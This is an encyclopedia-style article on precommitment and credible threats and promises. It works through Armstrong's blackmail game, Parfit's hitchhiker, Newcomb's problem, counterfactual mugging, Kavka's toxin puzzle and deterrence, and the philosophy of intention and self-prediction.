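# Precommitment: how known dispositions or readable source code make a commitment credible

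## Why threats and promises are hard to believe

In game theory and the philosophy of choice, an agent is precommitted when its future action is settled before the occasion for it arrives. The agent may be a person, a government or a computer program. Philosophers and economists are interested in precommitment mainly because of its effect on other people. Someone who makes a threat or a promise tries to change another party's choice by saying what he will do later, and he fails if the other party doesn't believe him. *Strategic moves and commitment*, a chapter of an online text on behavioural economics, gives the example of a parent who threatens to withhold dessert if a child leaves her bedroom messy, or promises dessert if she cleans it.

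Carrying out a threat or promise is often unpleasant or harmful for the agent who made it, and by then the agent has nothing left to gain from doing so. If a parent threatens to withhold dessert and the child still refuses to tidy her room, carrying out the threat means sitting through the crying while the room stays a mess. A child who foresees this has little reason to tidy. The counterpart is the other party, whose choice depends on what it expects the agent to do. A threat or promise is credible when the counterpart has good reason to expect the agent to carry it out. It is not obvious what that reason could be when both sides can see that the agent won't benefit from following through.

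### The baron and the countess

Stuart Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* (2010) illustrates the difficulty with a small game. It gives his understanding of a model that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory and artificial intelligence, had presented at a workshop. The Countess of Rectitude has had an affair with Baron Chastity. The baron demands money and threatens to reveal the affair unless she pays, although the scandal would hurt him as much as her. She pays or refuses, and he then reveals the affair or keeps quiet. The table gives each person's utility for each outcome, a number for how good the outcome is for that person overall, with the baron's number first.

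| | Countess pays | Countess refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Baron reveals | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
| Baron stays silent | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

All eight numbers come from two ingredients: exposure costs each of them 100, and a payment moves 10 from her to him.

Game theorists solve games like this by backward induction. They work out what the last mover would do in every possible position, then find the earlier mover's best choice given those responses. If the countess refuses to pay, the baron gets −100 by revealing the secret and 0 by keeping quiet, so he keeps quiet. If she pays, he gets −90 by revealing it and 10 by keeping quiet, so he still keeps quiet. The countess can predict this. She gets −10 by paying and 0 by refusing, so she refuses, and the baron does not carry out his threat.

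The baron's threat is hard to believe largely because he would lose something by carrying it out. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, reserved the word "threat" for such cases. In his terms, an announcement that one will do X unless the listener does Y is a warning if X would be worse only for the listener, and a threat if X would be worse for both speaker and listener. A stranger who had found out about the affair would be giving the countess a warning if he had nothing to lose by publishing it, and she would find him easier to believe for that reason.

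Now suppose the only change is that the baron chooses a policy, a rule that gives an action for each move the countess might make, and the countess takes that policy as fixed. Armstrong calls these rules "tactics". She has two possible moves and he has two possible replies to each, so he has four policies. Her best response to a policy is the move that gives her at least as much as any other under that policy.

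| Baron's policy | Her payoff if she pays | Her payoff if she refuses | Her best response | Result (baron, countess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not-a-word": silent whatever she does | −10 | 0 | refuse | 0, 0 |
| "Blabbermouth": reveal whatever she does | −110 | −100 | refuse | −100, −100 |
| "Anti-blackmail": reveal if she pays, silent if she refuses | −110 | 0 | refuse | 0, 0 |
| "Blackmail": silent if she pays, reveal if she refuses | −10 | −100 | pay | 10, −10 |

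Only the blackmail policy gets the baron any money. The payoffs are the same as before, and so is the countess's way of choosing. She pays because refusal now leads to −100, and to avoid that she would hand over anything short of 100. The baron, for his part, never has to reveal a thing. Armstrong draws the odd consequence that the threatened act could be as dreadful for the baron as he likes. He could add that he will burn his palace and sell his children into slavery, and so long as the countess still takes the policy as fixed, the addition costs him nothing. (In life, of course, each flourish would make him harder to believe.)

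The countess doesn't have to be certain that he would carry out his threat, either. Suppose she trusts him to keep quiet if she pays, and thinks he would reveal the affair with probability *p* if she refuses. She then loses 100*p* on average by refusing and 10 by paying, so she should pay if *p* is above one in ten. That threshold is low, but by backward induction *p* is zero. The other half of the policy, silence in exchange for payment, is a promise, and it is easy to believe because silence is worth 100 more to him than exposure whether she pays or not.

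The two analyses disagree because they start from different models. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. The blackmail policy paired with payment is a Nash equilibrium because he can't do better than 10 if she pays, and she can't do better than −10 given his policy. "Not-a-word" paired with refusal is also one. As *Subgame Perfection*, a chapter of an online game theory text, points out, a Nash equilibrium can depend on commitments that nobody would honour, provided that play never reaches the point where someone would have to honour them. Game theorists who want to exclude such cases require sensible play at every point in the game, including points the players never reach. Only one of the baron's four policies, "not-a-word", meets this requirement.

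Martin Osborne's textbook chapter *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* traces the difference to how each kind of model handles time. In a strategic game, each player picks a plan at the start and cannot revise it. An extensive game follows the decisions in order, so the baron can reconsider after the countess refuses. The blackmail equilibrium therefore comes from a model in which he is committed from the start.

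Armstrong acknowledges that the baron must move after the countess, so that he can react to her act and she can't react to his. The baron must also be able to precommit to the blackmail policy, and the countess must find that precommitment plausible. The order of play meets the first condition, but nothing in the payoffs meets the other two. A commenter under the post complained that Armstrong had assumed away almost all of the difficult parts, since it is extremely hard to precommit credibly to something one would clearly rather not do. The complaint seems fair, though the model does isolate what the baron would have to supply.

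Penalties can supply some credibility. If keeping quiet after a refusal would cost the baron more than 100, for example because he would forfeit a bond, then revealing becomes his better move, and the countess need only look at the new payoffs to believe his threat. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such ways of binding oneself. Reputation also helps, to a point. Parfit observes that a person who merely appears trustworthy will often keep his promises to preserve the appearance, but will break the ones he can break in secret. Neither penalties nor reputation help in a single encounter with no bond and no audience.

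### A promise in the desert

Promises fail for the same reason, and the failure can leave both parties worse off. Parfit imagines a man whose car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The man manages to stop the only other driver, a stranger. He can't pay now, but he promises a great reward if the stranger will drive him home. Parfit calls the man "transparent" because a blush or his tone of voice gives him away whenever he lies. He is also "never self-denying", meaning he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying the reward would be worse for him. He knows he wouldn't pay, and the driver can tell, so the man spends the night in the desert.

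Parfit argues that the man cannot simply decide to keep his promise, even though deciding to would help him. The man knows that he never acts against his own interest and that after the drive he would be better off not paying. He therefore knows that he won't pay, and nobody can decide to do what he knows he won't do. To get home, he would have had to be trustworthy, and so disposed to keep promises even at a loss to himself. Parfit blames the cold night on the man's disposition rather than on anything he did, because at each point no other act open to him would have been better for him.

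Yudkowsky's version raises the stakes and is now the better known. The LessWrong Wiki's *Parfit's hitchhiker* quotes it. The traveller will die if he stays where he is, and the driver, who is good at reading tiny involuntary facial movements, will take him to town only if that is in the driver's own interest. The driver asks whether the traveller will pay him $100 from a cash machine when they arrive. The traveller says yes, but the driver sees that he is lying and leaves him to die. The driver could reach the same conclusion by backward induction, without reading faces. Once they are in town, the traveller gains nothing by paying, so if he cares only about what he can still affect, he will keep his money. A traveller who would pay anyway gets the ride and survives, and is only $100 poorer.

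Unlike the baron, who never has to act on his threat if it works, the hitchhiker has to go to the cash machine and pay if his promise works. The temptation to go back on a promise therefore comes after it has succeeded, rather than after it has failed, as with a threat.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem

The hitchhiker's driver has to trust him, but he doesn't have to trust the driver, who moves first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma each side would need to trust the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) tells the story of two robbers in separate cells, each of whom may confess or stay silent. If only one confesses, he goes free and his accomplice serves a long sentence. If both confess they both go to prison, with early parole, and if both stay silent they get token sentences. Only the order of the payoffs matters, and the New World Encyclopedia's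 *Prisoner's Dilemma* uses convenient numbers:

| | Other stays silent | Other confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Confess | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each robber gets a higher payoff by confessing, whether the other stays silent (5 against 3) or confesses (1 against 0). The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to confess, which leaves them with 1 each when they could have had 3 by staying silent. Talking beforehand would not help by itself, because a promise to stay silent does not change the payoffs, and each robber would still do better by breaking it.

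Newcomb's problem belongs with these cases, although it involves no promise. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent sees an opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000, and may take both or only the opaque one. Before the agent chooses, a predictor forecasts the choice. It puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to take both. The predictor is reliable, and the agent knows all of this.

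| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out two conflicting arguments about whether to take one box or both. The first is that the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and in either case taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. The second is that people who take both nearly always find the opaque box empty. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, an agent can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, given that he takes one box. Given that he takes both, he can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 plus 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. Any accuracy above 50.05 percent gives taking one box the higher expected payoff.

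Each line of reasoning has a theory behind it. On evidential decision theory, one should choose the act that would be the best news, weighing each outcome by its probability given that one performs the act. On causal decision theory, one should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed what the act cannot influence. On Boris Kment's account in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, the first theory evaluates an option by its evidential connections to possible outcomes, and the second by the agent's beliefs about its causal connections to them. An evidential decision theorist takes one box and a causal decision theorist takes both. Critics of the causal view point out that people who take one box end up richer. Its defenders reply that the problem is unusual and rewards irrationality, and the dispute is still open.

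The predictor's forecast serves the same purpose as the driver's reading of the hitchhiker's face. Before the forecast, the agent benefits from being disposed to take one box, but afterward, taking both adds $1,000 to what the agent would otherwise get. Causal decision theorists can accept both points. As the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry explains, they may hold that cultivating a disposition to take one box is rational even though taking one box is still irrational. Parfit's man is in much the same position, since he would gain by becoming trustworthy but lose each time he paid up.

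Evidential decision theory wins the million in Newcomb's problem but doesn't get the hitchhiker out of the desert. According to an entry on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for researchers, evidential and causal agents both die there. In Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses before looking inside the box, so the choice is evidence about what the box contains. The traveller at the cash machine can already see that he is in town, so paying would give him no evidence about anything he still wants to learn.

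### What the cases ask for

A disposition is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, and the baron and the hitchhiker would both benefit from one they lack. A program's source code plays the same role, because its instructions determine what the program does on every input. People have no such document to share, but when Armstrong recasts his two aristocrats as programs, they exchange source code, and the countess can run the baron's code to find his policy instead of taking his word for it.

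The University of Chicago's *Game Theory Key Terms* defines commitment as the "ability to choose and stick with an action that might later be costly". The baron would need this ability after a refusal and the hitchhiker at the cash machine, but it helps them only if the other party knows about it beforehand.

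## What counts as precommitting

Writers on precommitment agree that it involves settling a future action in advance, but they disagree about what can settle it. The baron, for example, wants it settled that he will reveal the affair if the countess refuses to pay. He could leave a letter with a messenger who will publish it at noon unless she has paid, and who will ignore any later orders. That removes his option of keeping quiet. He could instead post a bond that he forfeits if he keeps quiet after a refusal, which leaves him the option but lowers its payoff. If he is a vindictive man who punishes every refusal, his policy already fixes what he will do, without a messenger or bond. Finally, he might know with certainty that he will reveal the affair, whatever makes that true.

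An agent can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. A driver whose steering has failed has lost the option of turning, but if he hasn't noticed, he doesn't know what he is about to do.

### Removing options and changing payoffs

Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), imagines a man who wants to buy a house for $16,000 although it is worth $20,000 to him. The seller has no reason to believe him when he says that $16,000 is his limit. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than that. Before the bet, paying $17,000 would have left him $3,000 better off. Now it would leave him $2,000 worse off, and he can show the seller the contract. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) Schelling makes a related point about promises. Nobody wants to face a lawsuit, but a borrower whom the lender could not sue would have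 trouble getting a loan, because the prospect of a suit is what will make repayment the better choice for him later. (Parfit's stranded man would have been glad of a court that enforced midnight promises.)

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), the economist Robert Strotz showed that someone who discounts future benefits at anything other than a constant rate will tend to abandon his own plans, even when nothing unexpected happens. Suppose a man divides the value of any sum by one plus the number of days he must wait for it. Offered $100 in ten days or $120 in eleven, he values them at about 9.1 and 10, so he plans to wait for the $120. On the tenth day, he values the $100 at 100 and the $120, still a day away, at 60, so he takes the $100.

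Strotz described two ways for the man to cope. He can pick the best plan among those he will actually follow, which Strotz called consistent planning, or he can precommit, for example by arranging today that nobody will pay him anything before the eleventh day. Strotz took his epigraph from the *Odyssey*, where Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

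The philosopher Jon Elster also named a book after Ulysses. As Verbeek (2007) reports in *Rational Self-Commitment*, Elster holds that a person commits herself if she acts now to remove at least one of her later options without adding any. The binding must also be easier and require less sacrifice than doing the preferred act later without it. Verbeek's own Ulysses is an office worker who wants to go home to dinner but passes a bar called the Sirens on the way, and expects to change his mind when his friends call out to him. On Elster's advice, he would take another route so that he could no longer go in.

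By this definition the man buying the house has not committed himself, since he can still pay $17,000, though he would regret it. One could reply that he can no longer pay $17,000 and keep his $5,000, so whether he has removed an option or changed a payoff depends partly on how finely one describes the options. The distinction still matters in practice, because a locked door keeps Ulysses out of the bar whatever he wants by then, while a fine keeps him out only if it is large enough and he still cares about money.

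### Deciding without binding

People usually settle what they will do just by deciding, without ropes or bets. Verbeek calls Elster's methods causal commitment, because they work by changing the agent's circumstances, and contrasts them with rational commitment, in which an earlier decision itself gives the agent a reason to act. Buying a non-refundable ticket to a conference changes the buyer's circumstances, but Verbeek thinks that someone who has only decided to go is also committed.

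The philosopher Scott Shapiro argues that decisions can be causal after all, because a genuine decision to go home removes the option of entering the bar, just as taking the other route would. Verbeek objects that deciding would then be a perfect cure for weakness of will, since nobody could fail to do what he had really decided to do. It would also be impossible to blame Ulysses for going back on his decision, because entering the bar would show that he had never made one. Verbeek wants to explain why Ulysses *should* not go in, rather than why he cannot.

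Verbeek's explanation draws on Michael Bratman's theory of plans. People have limited time and make mistakes under pressure, so they settle some matters early and don't reopen them without new information. Ulysses suspects that his judgement outside the bar will be worse than it is now, which gives him a reason to decide now and stick to the decision later. Verbeek contrasts him with Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls disgusting and foresees that in a few years he won't. Mark has no reason to think his later judgement will be worse, so he has no reason to swear off girls.

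This account gives the baron little help, because keeping quiet after a refusal would not be a mistake. Even when he issued the threat, he would have agreed that silence would then be the better choice, so he can't defend his plan as a protection against bad judgement. A counterpart also wants to know what the agent will do, and a plan of Verbeek's kind gives her little assurance of that, because he can abandon it even if he has reason to carry it out.

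### Formal and effective precommitment

An agent's act can also be fixed without the agent binding itself or deciding anything. The LessWrong wiki entry *Pre-Commitment* distinguishes formal from effective precommitment. An agent precommits formally by taking visible steps, such as announcing a plan in public, handing over a deposit or rewriting its source code. Effective precommitment requires no steps, because in a deterministic universe an agent is already precommitted to whatever it will do, and an observer who knew enough about the agent and its surroundings could predict the act. According to the entry, the only difference is that formal precommitment is easier to predict.

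Visible steps such as paying a deposit seem to do more than make an agent's behaviour easier to predict. They may also change it, since many people who hand over a deposit would have backed out without it. Effective precommitment, which only requires a policy that fixes one's act, is very easy to achieve. A hitchhiker who would keep his money after being rescued is effectively precommitted to keeping it, so a driver who predicts this leaves him in the desert. Effective precommitment helps the hitchhiker only if his policy is to pay.

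### The argument over source code

The same distinction lay behind a long dispute in 2010 among readers of *The Blackmail Equation*. The commenter FAWS asked why the countess couldn't have precommitted never to respond to blackmail. Another commenter answered that whoever precommits first wins. A sceptic then objected that there is no "first", because nobody ever makes a precommitment.

The sceptic's argument assumes that an agent's source code determines what it will do in every situation, including ones that never arise. "Source code" here is a metaphor that covers brains as well as programs. The other participants mostly accepted this assumption. FAWS preferred to speak of "having precommitted", partly because the phrase fits agents without literal source code.

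The participants were less willing to accept the next premise, that an agent cannot influence its code and can only carry it out. One replied that a program can edit its own code, recompile it and run the new version, if its existing instructions lead it to do so. The baron could even destroy every copy of his old code. The sceptic answered that the original code would then have produced the editing too, so anyone who knew the original would already know how the baron would eventually behave, and the edited code would matter only as evidence about the original.

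The two were describing one process at different levels. If the baron's original code leads him to install new code that reveals the affair when the countess refuses, he will reveal it under either description. The participant who defended rewriting conceded that he and the sceptic would probably make the same predictions about how agents behave. Still, the countess's immediate concern is the code that will be running when she refuses. The baron's original code is a good guide to that later code only if she can work out what edits it will make.

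The sceptic's other premise was that facts about an agent's policy do not change. FAWS replied with the example of someone who has considered a drastic plan but not yet adopted it. He would back out if the occasion arose at once, but would go through with it if the occasion arose five minutes later, after he had committed himself, because the plan would by then be his policy. The sceptic restated this as an agent who is not running a policy at 10:00, decides to adopt it at 10:30 and is running it at 11:00, and FAWS agreed.

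On this reading the agent has changed, but no fact about 11 o'clock has. In a deterministic world, a person's change of mind about what to do at 11 is one of the causes of what happens then, and was always going to be. The sceptic was warning against the easy mistake of thinking that the change of mind also changes what happens at 11, as if something else had been going to happen until the person intervened. This rules out a confused idea of precommitting but not the ordinary one, since people who sign contracts don't suppose that they are altering a future that was already fixed some other way.

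The sceptic concluded from these premises that an agent cannot decide to precommit, and can only tell the other player what its policy is, perhaps after discovering the policy itself. On this view, people who say they have "precommitted" mean that they have signalled their policy effectively. FAWS rejected this translation, and had first thought about precommitment in connection with time travel, where there is nobody to signal to. The objection is sound, because the baron's letter to the messenger binds him even if the countess never hears of it, although he then gains nothing from it.

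The commenter who had said that whoever precommits first wins defined precommitting differently, as "starting to be aware" that one's source code will certainly do a particular thing. Nobody knows their own code completely, and even someone who did would not necessarily know everything it would do. Before the baron makes his threat, he has to work out how he would act if the countess refused, which means partly simulating himself. He isn't precommitted until he has done this. Making the countess aware of it too is a separate step, called signalling.

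Under this definition, the baron can precommit at a particular time even if, as the sceptic holds, his code never changes, because he can learn one afternoon a fact that was true long before. But this knowledge helps him only if the act he foresees is the right one. A baron who reasons by backward induction is certain that he will keep quiet, so by this definition he has precommitted to silence.

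### Three test cases

Whether an act counts as precommitting can depend on which of the four notions is used. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, in *On Escalation* (1965), describes a driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window. In Newcomb's problem, the agent might try to precommit before or after the predictor makes its forecast.

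The remaining case is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posed on LessWrong in 2009. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that he would have paid $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega explains all this and asks for the $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100, or $4,950, and refusing has an expected value of zero. Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, paying only costs him $100. In the version that matters here, the coin fell before he had ever thought about such a case.

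| Notion | Driver throws away the wheel | Newcomb, before the forecast | Newcomb, after the forecast | Counterfactual mugging, never considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing options | Precommitted once the wheel is gone | Precommitted if he gives up access to the second box | He can still give it up, but too late to affect the forecast | Not precommitted |
| Changing payoffs | Not precommitted, since crashing is as bad as before | Precommitted if taking both boxes carries a penalty above $1,000 | He can still arrange a penalty, but too late to affect the forecast | Not precommitted |
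| Policy that fixes the act | Precommitted before he throws it | Precommitted to one box or to both | The same | Precommitted to paying or to refusing |
| Certainty about the act | Precommitted once he knows he can't steer | Precommitted if he has worked out what he will take | The same | Not precommitted until he works it out |

Throwing away the steering wheel is the clearest case of a lost option. A driver who instead bet his house that he wouldn't swerve would have changed his payoffs, but he would probably swerve anyway, since losing a house is better than a head-on crash. Even if, as the sceptic could say, the driver's policy already included throwing the wheel away, so that his driving straight was settled before the race began, it doesn't follow that the throw was only a signal. If the wheel had stuck, he might have lost his nerve and turned it. His policy leads him to drive straight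 by first removing his ability to swerve.

People who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem say that once the forecast is made, it is too late to secure the million. People who would take one box reply that an agent who takes only one will find the million there, so it was never out of reach. According to LessWrong, a precommitment earns the million if Omega can read it, and it binds the agent if he actually follows through. An agent can therefore have the kind of precommitment that Omega rewards without taking any formal step, as long as his policy is plain enough for Omega to read.

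*Notes on "Can you control the past"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains how such a policy can affect Omega's forecast before the agent acts. To make the forecast, Omega needs to reproduce only the agent's decision algorithm, not the whole person. The algorithm can run once in Omega's forecast and again in the agent's head. On this account, the agent influences the box Omega filled earlier in the sense that his choice and the forecast come from the same procedure. A causal decision theorist would accept this description but deny that it amounts to influence, because nothing the agent does when choosing changes the forecast.

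In counterfactual mugging, the person facing Omega does not even have an earlier decision to keep to. This differs from a similar-looking case of Verbeek's, in which a mother with one treat and two equally deserving children decides before a coin toss that Peter will get it on heads and Jane on tails. When the coin lands tails, it is fair that Jane gets the treat, because Peter would have got it on heads, and Verbeek argues that the mother's decision created this reason. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes that the troublesome verdicts in this area rest on something like cooperation with one's past self. For someone who had never considered the matter, this would have to mean cooperating with what his past self *would* have wanted.

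FAWS claimed to have been precommitted to paying by the time of reading the puzzle, but not a couple of years earlier. The sceptic challenged this by asking whether it would matter if Omega had tossed the coin a thousand years ago. FAWS said it wouldn't, because only the time of learning about the mugging counted. This is right as far as the agent's own motives go. Someone who hasn't learned how the coin fell still has a reason to bind himself to pay, provided that Omega hasn't yet made its forecast, but he no longer has one after learning that the coin landed tails.

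The sceptic thought that one should pay anyway, and that willingness to pay had to be a "passive" property of one's strategy rather than the result of an explicit decision. Decision theorists call an agent updateless if it follows the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it was in. Such an agent pays, even if it had never heard of Omega or thought about coins before. It doesn't need to know its own policy, because Omega can work that out. The baron, however, has to announce what he will do after a refusal, and he can't do that honestly unless he knows what he will do.

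## Being certain of what one will do

To threaten the countess honestly, the baron has to know what he would do after a refusal. One participant in the 2010 dispute went further and held that he is precommitted only once he is certain of it. There is a short argument that he can't be:

1. To be precommitted, the baron must be certain that he will reveal the affair if the countess refuses to pay.
2. He expects that, when the time comes, he will do whatever is then best for him.
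3. He knows that after a refusal, revealing will be worse for him than keeping quiet.
4. So he expects to keep quiet, and cannot be certain that he will reveal.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a baron who wants to be precommitted has to make one of them false. The easiest is the premise that revealing will be worse for him. If he would forfeit a large enough bond by not revealing, his habit of doing what is best for him becomes a reason to be certain that he will reveal. It is harder to see how he could become certain just by making up his mind, with the payoffs unchanged.

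### Intending to drink a toxin

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines an eccentric billionaire who offers a man $1 million if he intends at midnight tonight to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check for the intention at midnight. If it detects one, the money will be in his account by ten in the morning, hours before he is due to drink, and he can keep it whether he drinks or not.

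| | Drinks in the afternoon | Doesn't drink |
|---|---|---|
| Intends at midnight to drink | $1,000,000 and a day of illness | $1,000,000 |
| Doesn't intend to | A day of illness | Nothing |

The man would happily accept a day of illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon he either has the money or he doesn't, and either way he is better off not drinking, as he can already see at midnight. He could try to intend to drink then and change his mind in the morning, but if he plans to change his mind, he doesn't intend to drink.

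In Kavka's story, the man offered the prize looks for a reason to drink the toxin. His son, a Pentagon strategist, suggests hiring a hitman to kill him if he doesn't drink, or signing a contract that would give everything he owns to the political party he likes least. His daughter, a lawyer, finds that the billionaire's terms forbid such incentives, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. He then looks for evidence that earlier winners all drank, which would make his case resemble Newcomb's problem, but learns that nobody has had the offer before. As midnight approaches, he grits his teeth and mutters that he will drink the toxin.

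Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting. If they were commands one gives oneself, the man could form the intention by muttering it. He would get a million dollars for intending to drink the toxin, but he has no reason to drink it. People can't believe whatever they like, because they need evidence, and Kavka thinks that "our intentions are constrained by our reasons for action" in much the same way.

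Verbeek's reason for sticking to plans doesn't help the man with the toxin, because he expects to judge tomorrow, correctly, that he shouldn't drink it. Mele observes in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* that most commentators have asked whether the man could *rationally* intend to drink, but that the puzzle also raises questions about intending itself. The difference matters to the baron because even an irrational intention would be enough for him if it lasted until the countess refused.

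The hitchhiker in the desert faces almost the same test, except that a driver, rather than a scanner, judges his intention. He too would gladly pay, and the only obstacle is that he foresees having no reason to pay when the time comes.

### The paradox of deterrence

Kavka had already found this gap between intending and acting in nuclear strategy, where the intention is conditional, like the baron's. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), he describes a nation that believes only the threat of retaliation will prevent a nuclear attack. It fears that its rival would learn of a bluff through leaks or spies, so it must really intend to retaliate. But it also recognises that retaliating after an attack would kill millions of innocent people, and that the moral reasons against doing so would be conclusive.

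Kavka draws three conclusions about someone in this position, each of which sounds absurd. It would be right for him to form the intention to retaliate, although retaliating would be wrong. If he is rational and morally good, he cannot form that intention. He therefore ought to try to corrupt himself until he can.

The claim that he cannot form the intention rests on a dilemma. If he doesn't accept that the conclusive moral reasons against retaliating are conclusive for him, he isn't morally good. If he accepts this but is still disposed to retaliate, he isn't rational. The same reasoning applies to the baron, although his obstacle is self-interest rather than morality. Kavka mentions a small country that could deter a larger one by being disposed to resist any invasion, even if resistance would be suicidal.

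A vengeful person escapes the dilemma because he wants to punish the offence whatever the harm to himself. So the premise that the baron will do what is best for him at the time is false of some barons. A baron who fits the premise would have to change his character, perhaps through a programme of re-education, as Kavka suggests. Strategists had considered handing the decision to retaliate to people known to be eager for revenge, or to machines that would retaliate automatically. Kavka adds that one can also hand it to one's own future self. Someone who does this treats his own character as something to be shaped from outside, like a lazy student who enrols at a good college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits.

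Kavka concedes that few real situations fit his description, because deterrence depends only on what the other side believes and bluffing is usually promising. The philosopher David Lewis, who takes Kavka's side in *Devil's Bargains*, also warns against assuming that every case of deterrence is paradoxical. The baron's case is paradoxical if the countess can tell when he is bluffing.

### Predicting and deciding

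On the day the baron starts his re-education, he still thinks revealing the affair would be foolish, and he does not intend to do it. But he may have good evidence that in a month he will be a man who would reveal it. He would then know his future action from evidence, as he might know someone else's.

Elizabeth Anscombe illustrates the difference between this kind of knowledge and the ordinary kind in *Intention* (1957). In her example, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the contents of the basket don't match the detective's record, the record is wrong, but if they don't match the shopping list, the shopper has made the mistake. A prediction is like the detective's record, and an intention is like the list.

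Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, distinguishes prediction from decision by the question each answers. A tennis player who asks whether she will lose the match needs evidence, such as her opponent's form. If she asks whether *to* lose it, she needs reasons to lose, such as saving her strength. Answering either question can lead her to believe that she will lose. A baron who has avenged every slight can predict from his record that he will reveal the affair, and can also decide to reveal it because he wants revenge. The baron who does whatever is best for him can neither predict that he will reveal it nor decide to, since his record and his reasons both point to silence.

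A person can be certain, by prediction, that he will do something he doesn't now intend to do. Hieronymi imagines someone who pays neuroscientists to make sure he decides to take a walk at 7:30 every morning. One cold morning he decides to stay on the couch, but remains confident that the scientists will change his mind by 7:30. The baron could hire the same neuroscientists to make sure he decides to reveal the affair after any refusal. He could then be certain that he would reveal it while still thinking it a terrible idea. The billionaire wouldn't pay for this certainty, because he is buying an intention, but the countess would pay, because she cares only about what the baron will do. In this respect the baron's task is easier than that of the man with the toxin.

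A person can intend to do something without being certain of doing it. The philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre described a gambler who has sincerely resolved to quit but finds at the gaming table that the resolution won't keep him from playing unless he makes it again. On Hieronymi's reading, the gambler's mistake is to treat a decision as settling the future without further effort from him.

In *Practical Reflection* (1989), David Velleman treats an intention as a belief about what one will do that makes itself true. On his view, people want to understand their own behaviour, so they tend to do what they expect of themselves, and they can form the belief without prior evidence. If Velleman is right, the baron could become certain that he will reveal simply by coming to expect it, provided that the expectation would make him do it. Such an expectation might well be enough to get him to take an afternoon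 walk. For it to make him accept a loss of 100, his wish to understand himself would have to be remarkably strong, and if he doubts that it is, he also has reason to doubt that he will reveal.

In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), Berislav Marušić considers people who promise or resolve to do something despite evidence that they may fail. A smoker who resolves to quit knows how many smokers relapse. If he believes he will succeed, he seems to ignore the evidence, and if he doesn't, his resolution seems insincere. Marušić answers that because quitting is up to the smoker, he may base his belief that he will quit on his reasons for quitting, and treat the statistics as a measure of how hard it will be. Hieronymi agrees that the smoker should plan for the difficulty, but thinks he may also use the statistics to predict what he will do. She acknowledges that this may leave her without a solution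 to Marušić's problem.

Marušić's answer suits a smoker better than it suits the baron, because the smoker will have excellent reasons to abstain tomorrow, while the baron will have no reason to reveal. The countess can't use it either. She has to go by the evidence, because what the baron does isn't up to her.

### Whether deliberation excludes self-prediction

Some philosophers hold that deliberation crowds out prediction, meaning that a person cannot predict an act while still deciding whether to do it. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes two versions of this claim. On the weak thesis, a person choosing among options assigns none of them a probability of zero or one. On the strong thesis, which Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defend, the person assigns them no probabilities at all.

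They argue partly that probabilities for one's own choices would be useless. To choose between red and white wine, a person needs to know how much he would enjoy each, and the probability that he will order the red doesn't help. Their other argument concerns bets. Decision theorists often measure a person's probability for an event by the odds at which he would bet on it. Someone who refuses to pay 1 for a ticket that pays 2 if it rains apparently thinks rain is less likely than not. Someone who will pay 900 for a ticket that pays 1,050 if an event happens apparently gives that event a probability of at least six in seven.

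Suppose the countess has refused, and a bookmaker offers the baron tickets that pay out if he reveals the affair. Keeping quiet is worth 0 to him and revealing is worth −100. He refuses to pay 1 for a ticket that pays 2, because revealing the affair to win would leave him with −99. He agrees to pay 900 for a ticket that pays 1,050, because he can then reveal the affair and end up with 50. The first choice implies a probability of at most one half and the second a probability of at least six in seven. As Rabinowicz reconstructs Spohn's argument, a person's willingness to bet on his own act depends on the net gain and not on the odds, so we can't infer a probability from his bets.

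Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, reaches a similar result with a different argument. Someone who prefers option *a* to option *b* would pay any price up to the full prize for a ticket that wins if he does *a*, since he can buy the ticket and then do *a*. If betting odds measure probability, he is certain that he will do *a*. But Levi thinks that someone choosing must regard each option as a serious possibility. If *a* is certain, then *b* was never an option, and principles of rational choice have nothing to rule out. Levi says that a deliberating agent could have probabilities for his own options only as "a useless epiphenomenon", because they couldn't guide his bets and choices as probabilities usually do. He doesn't claim that such probabilities are contradictory.

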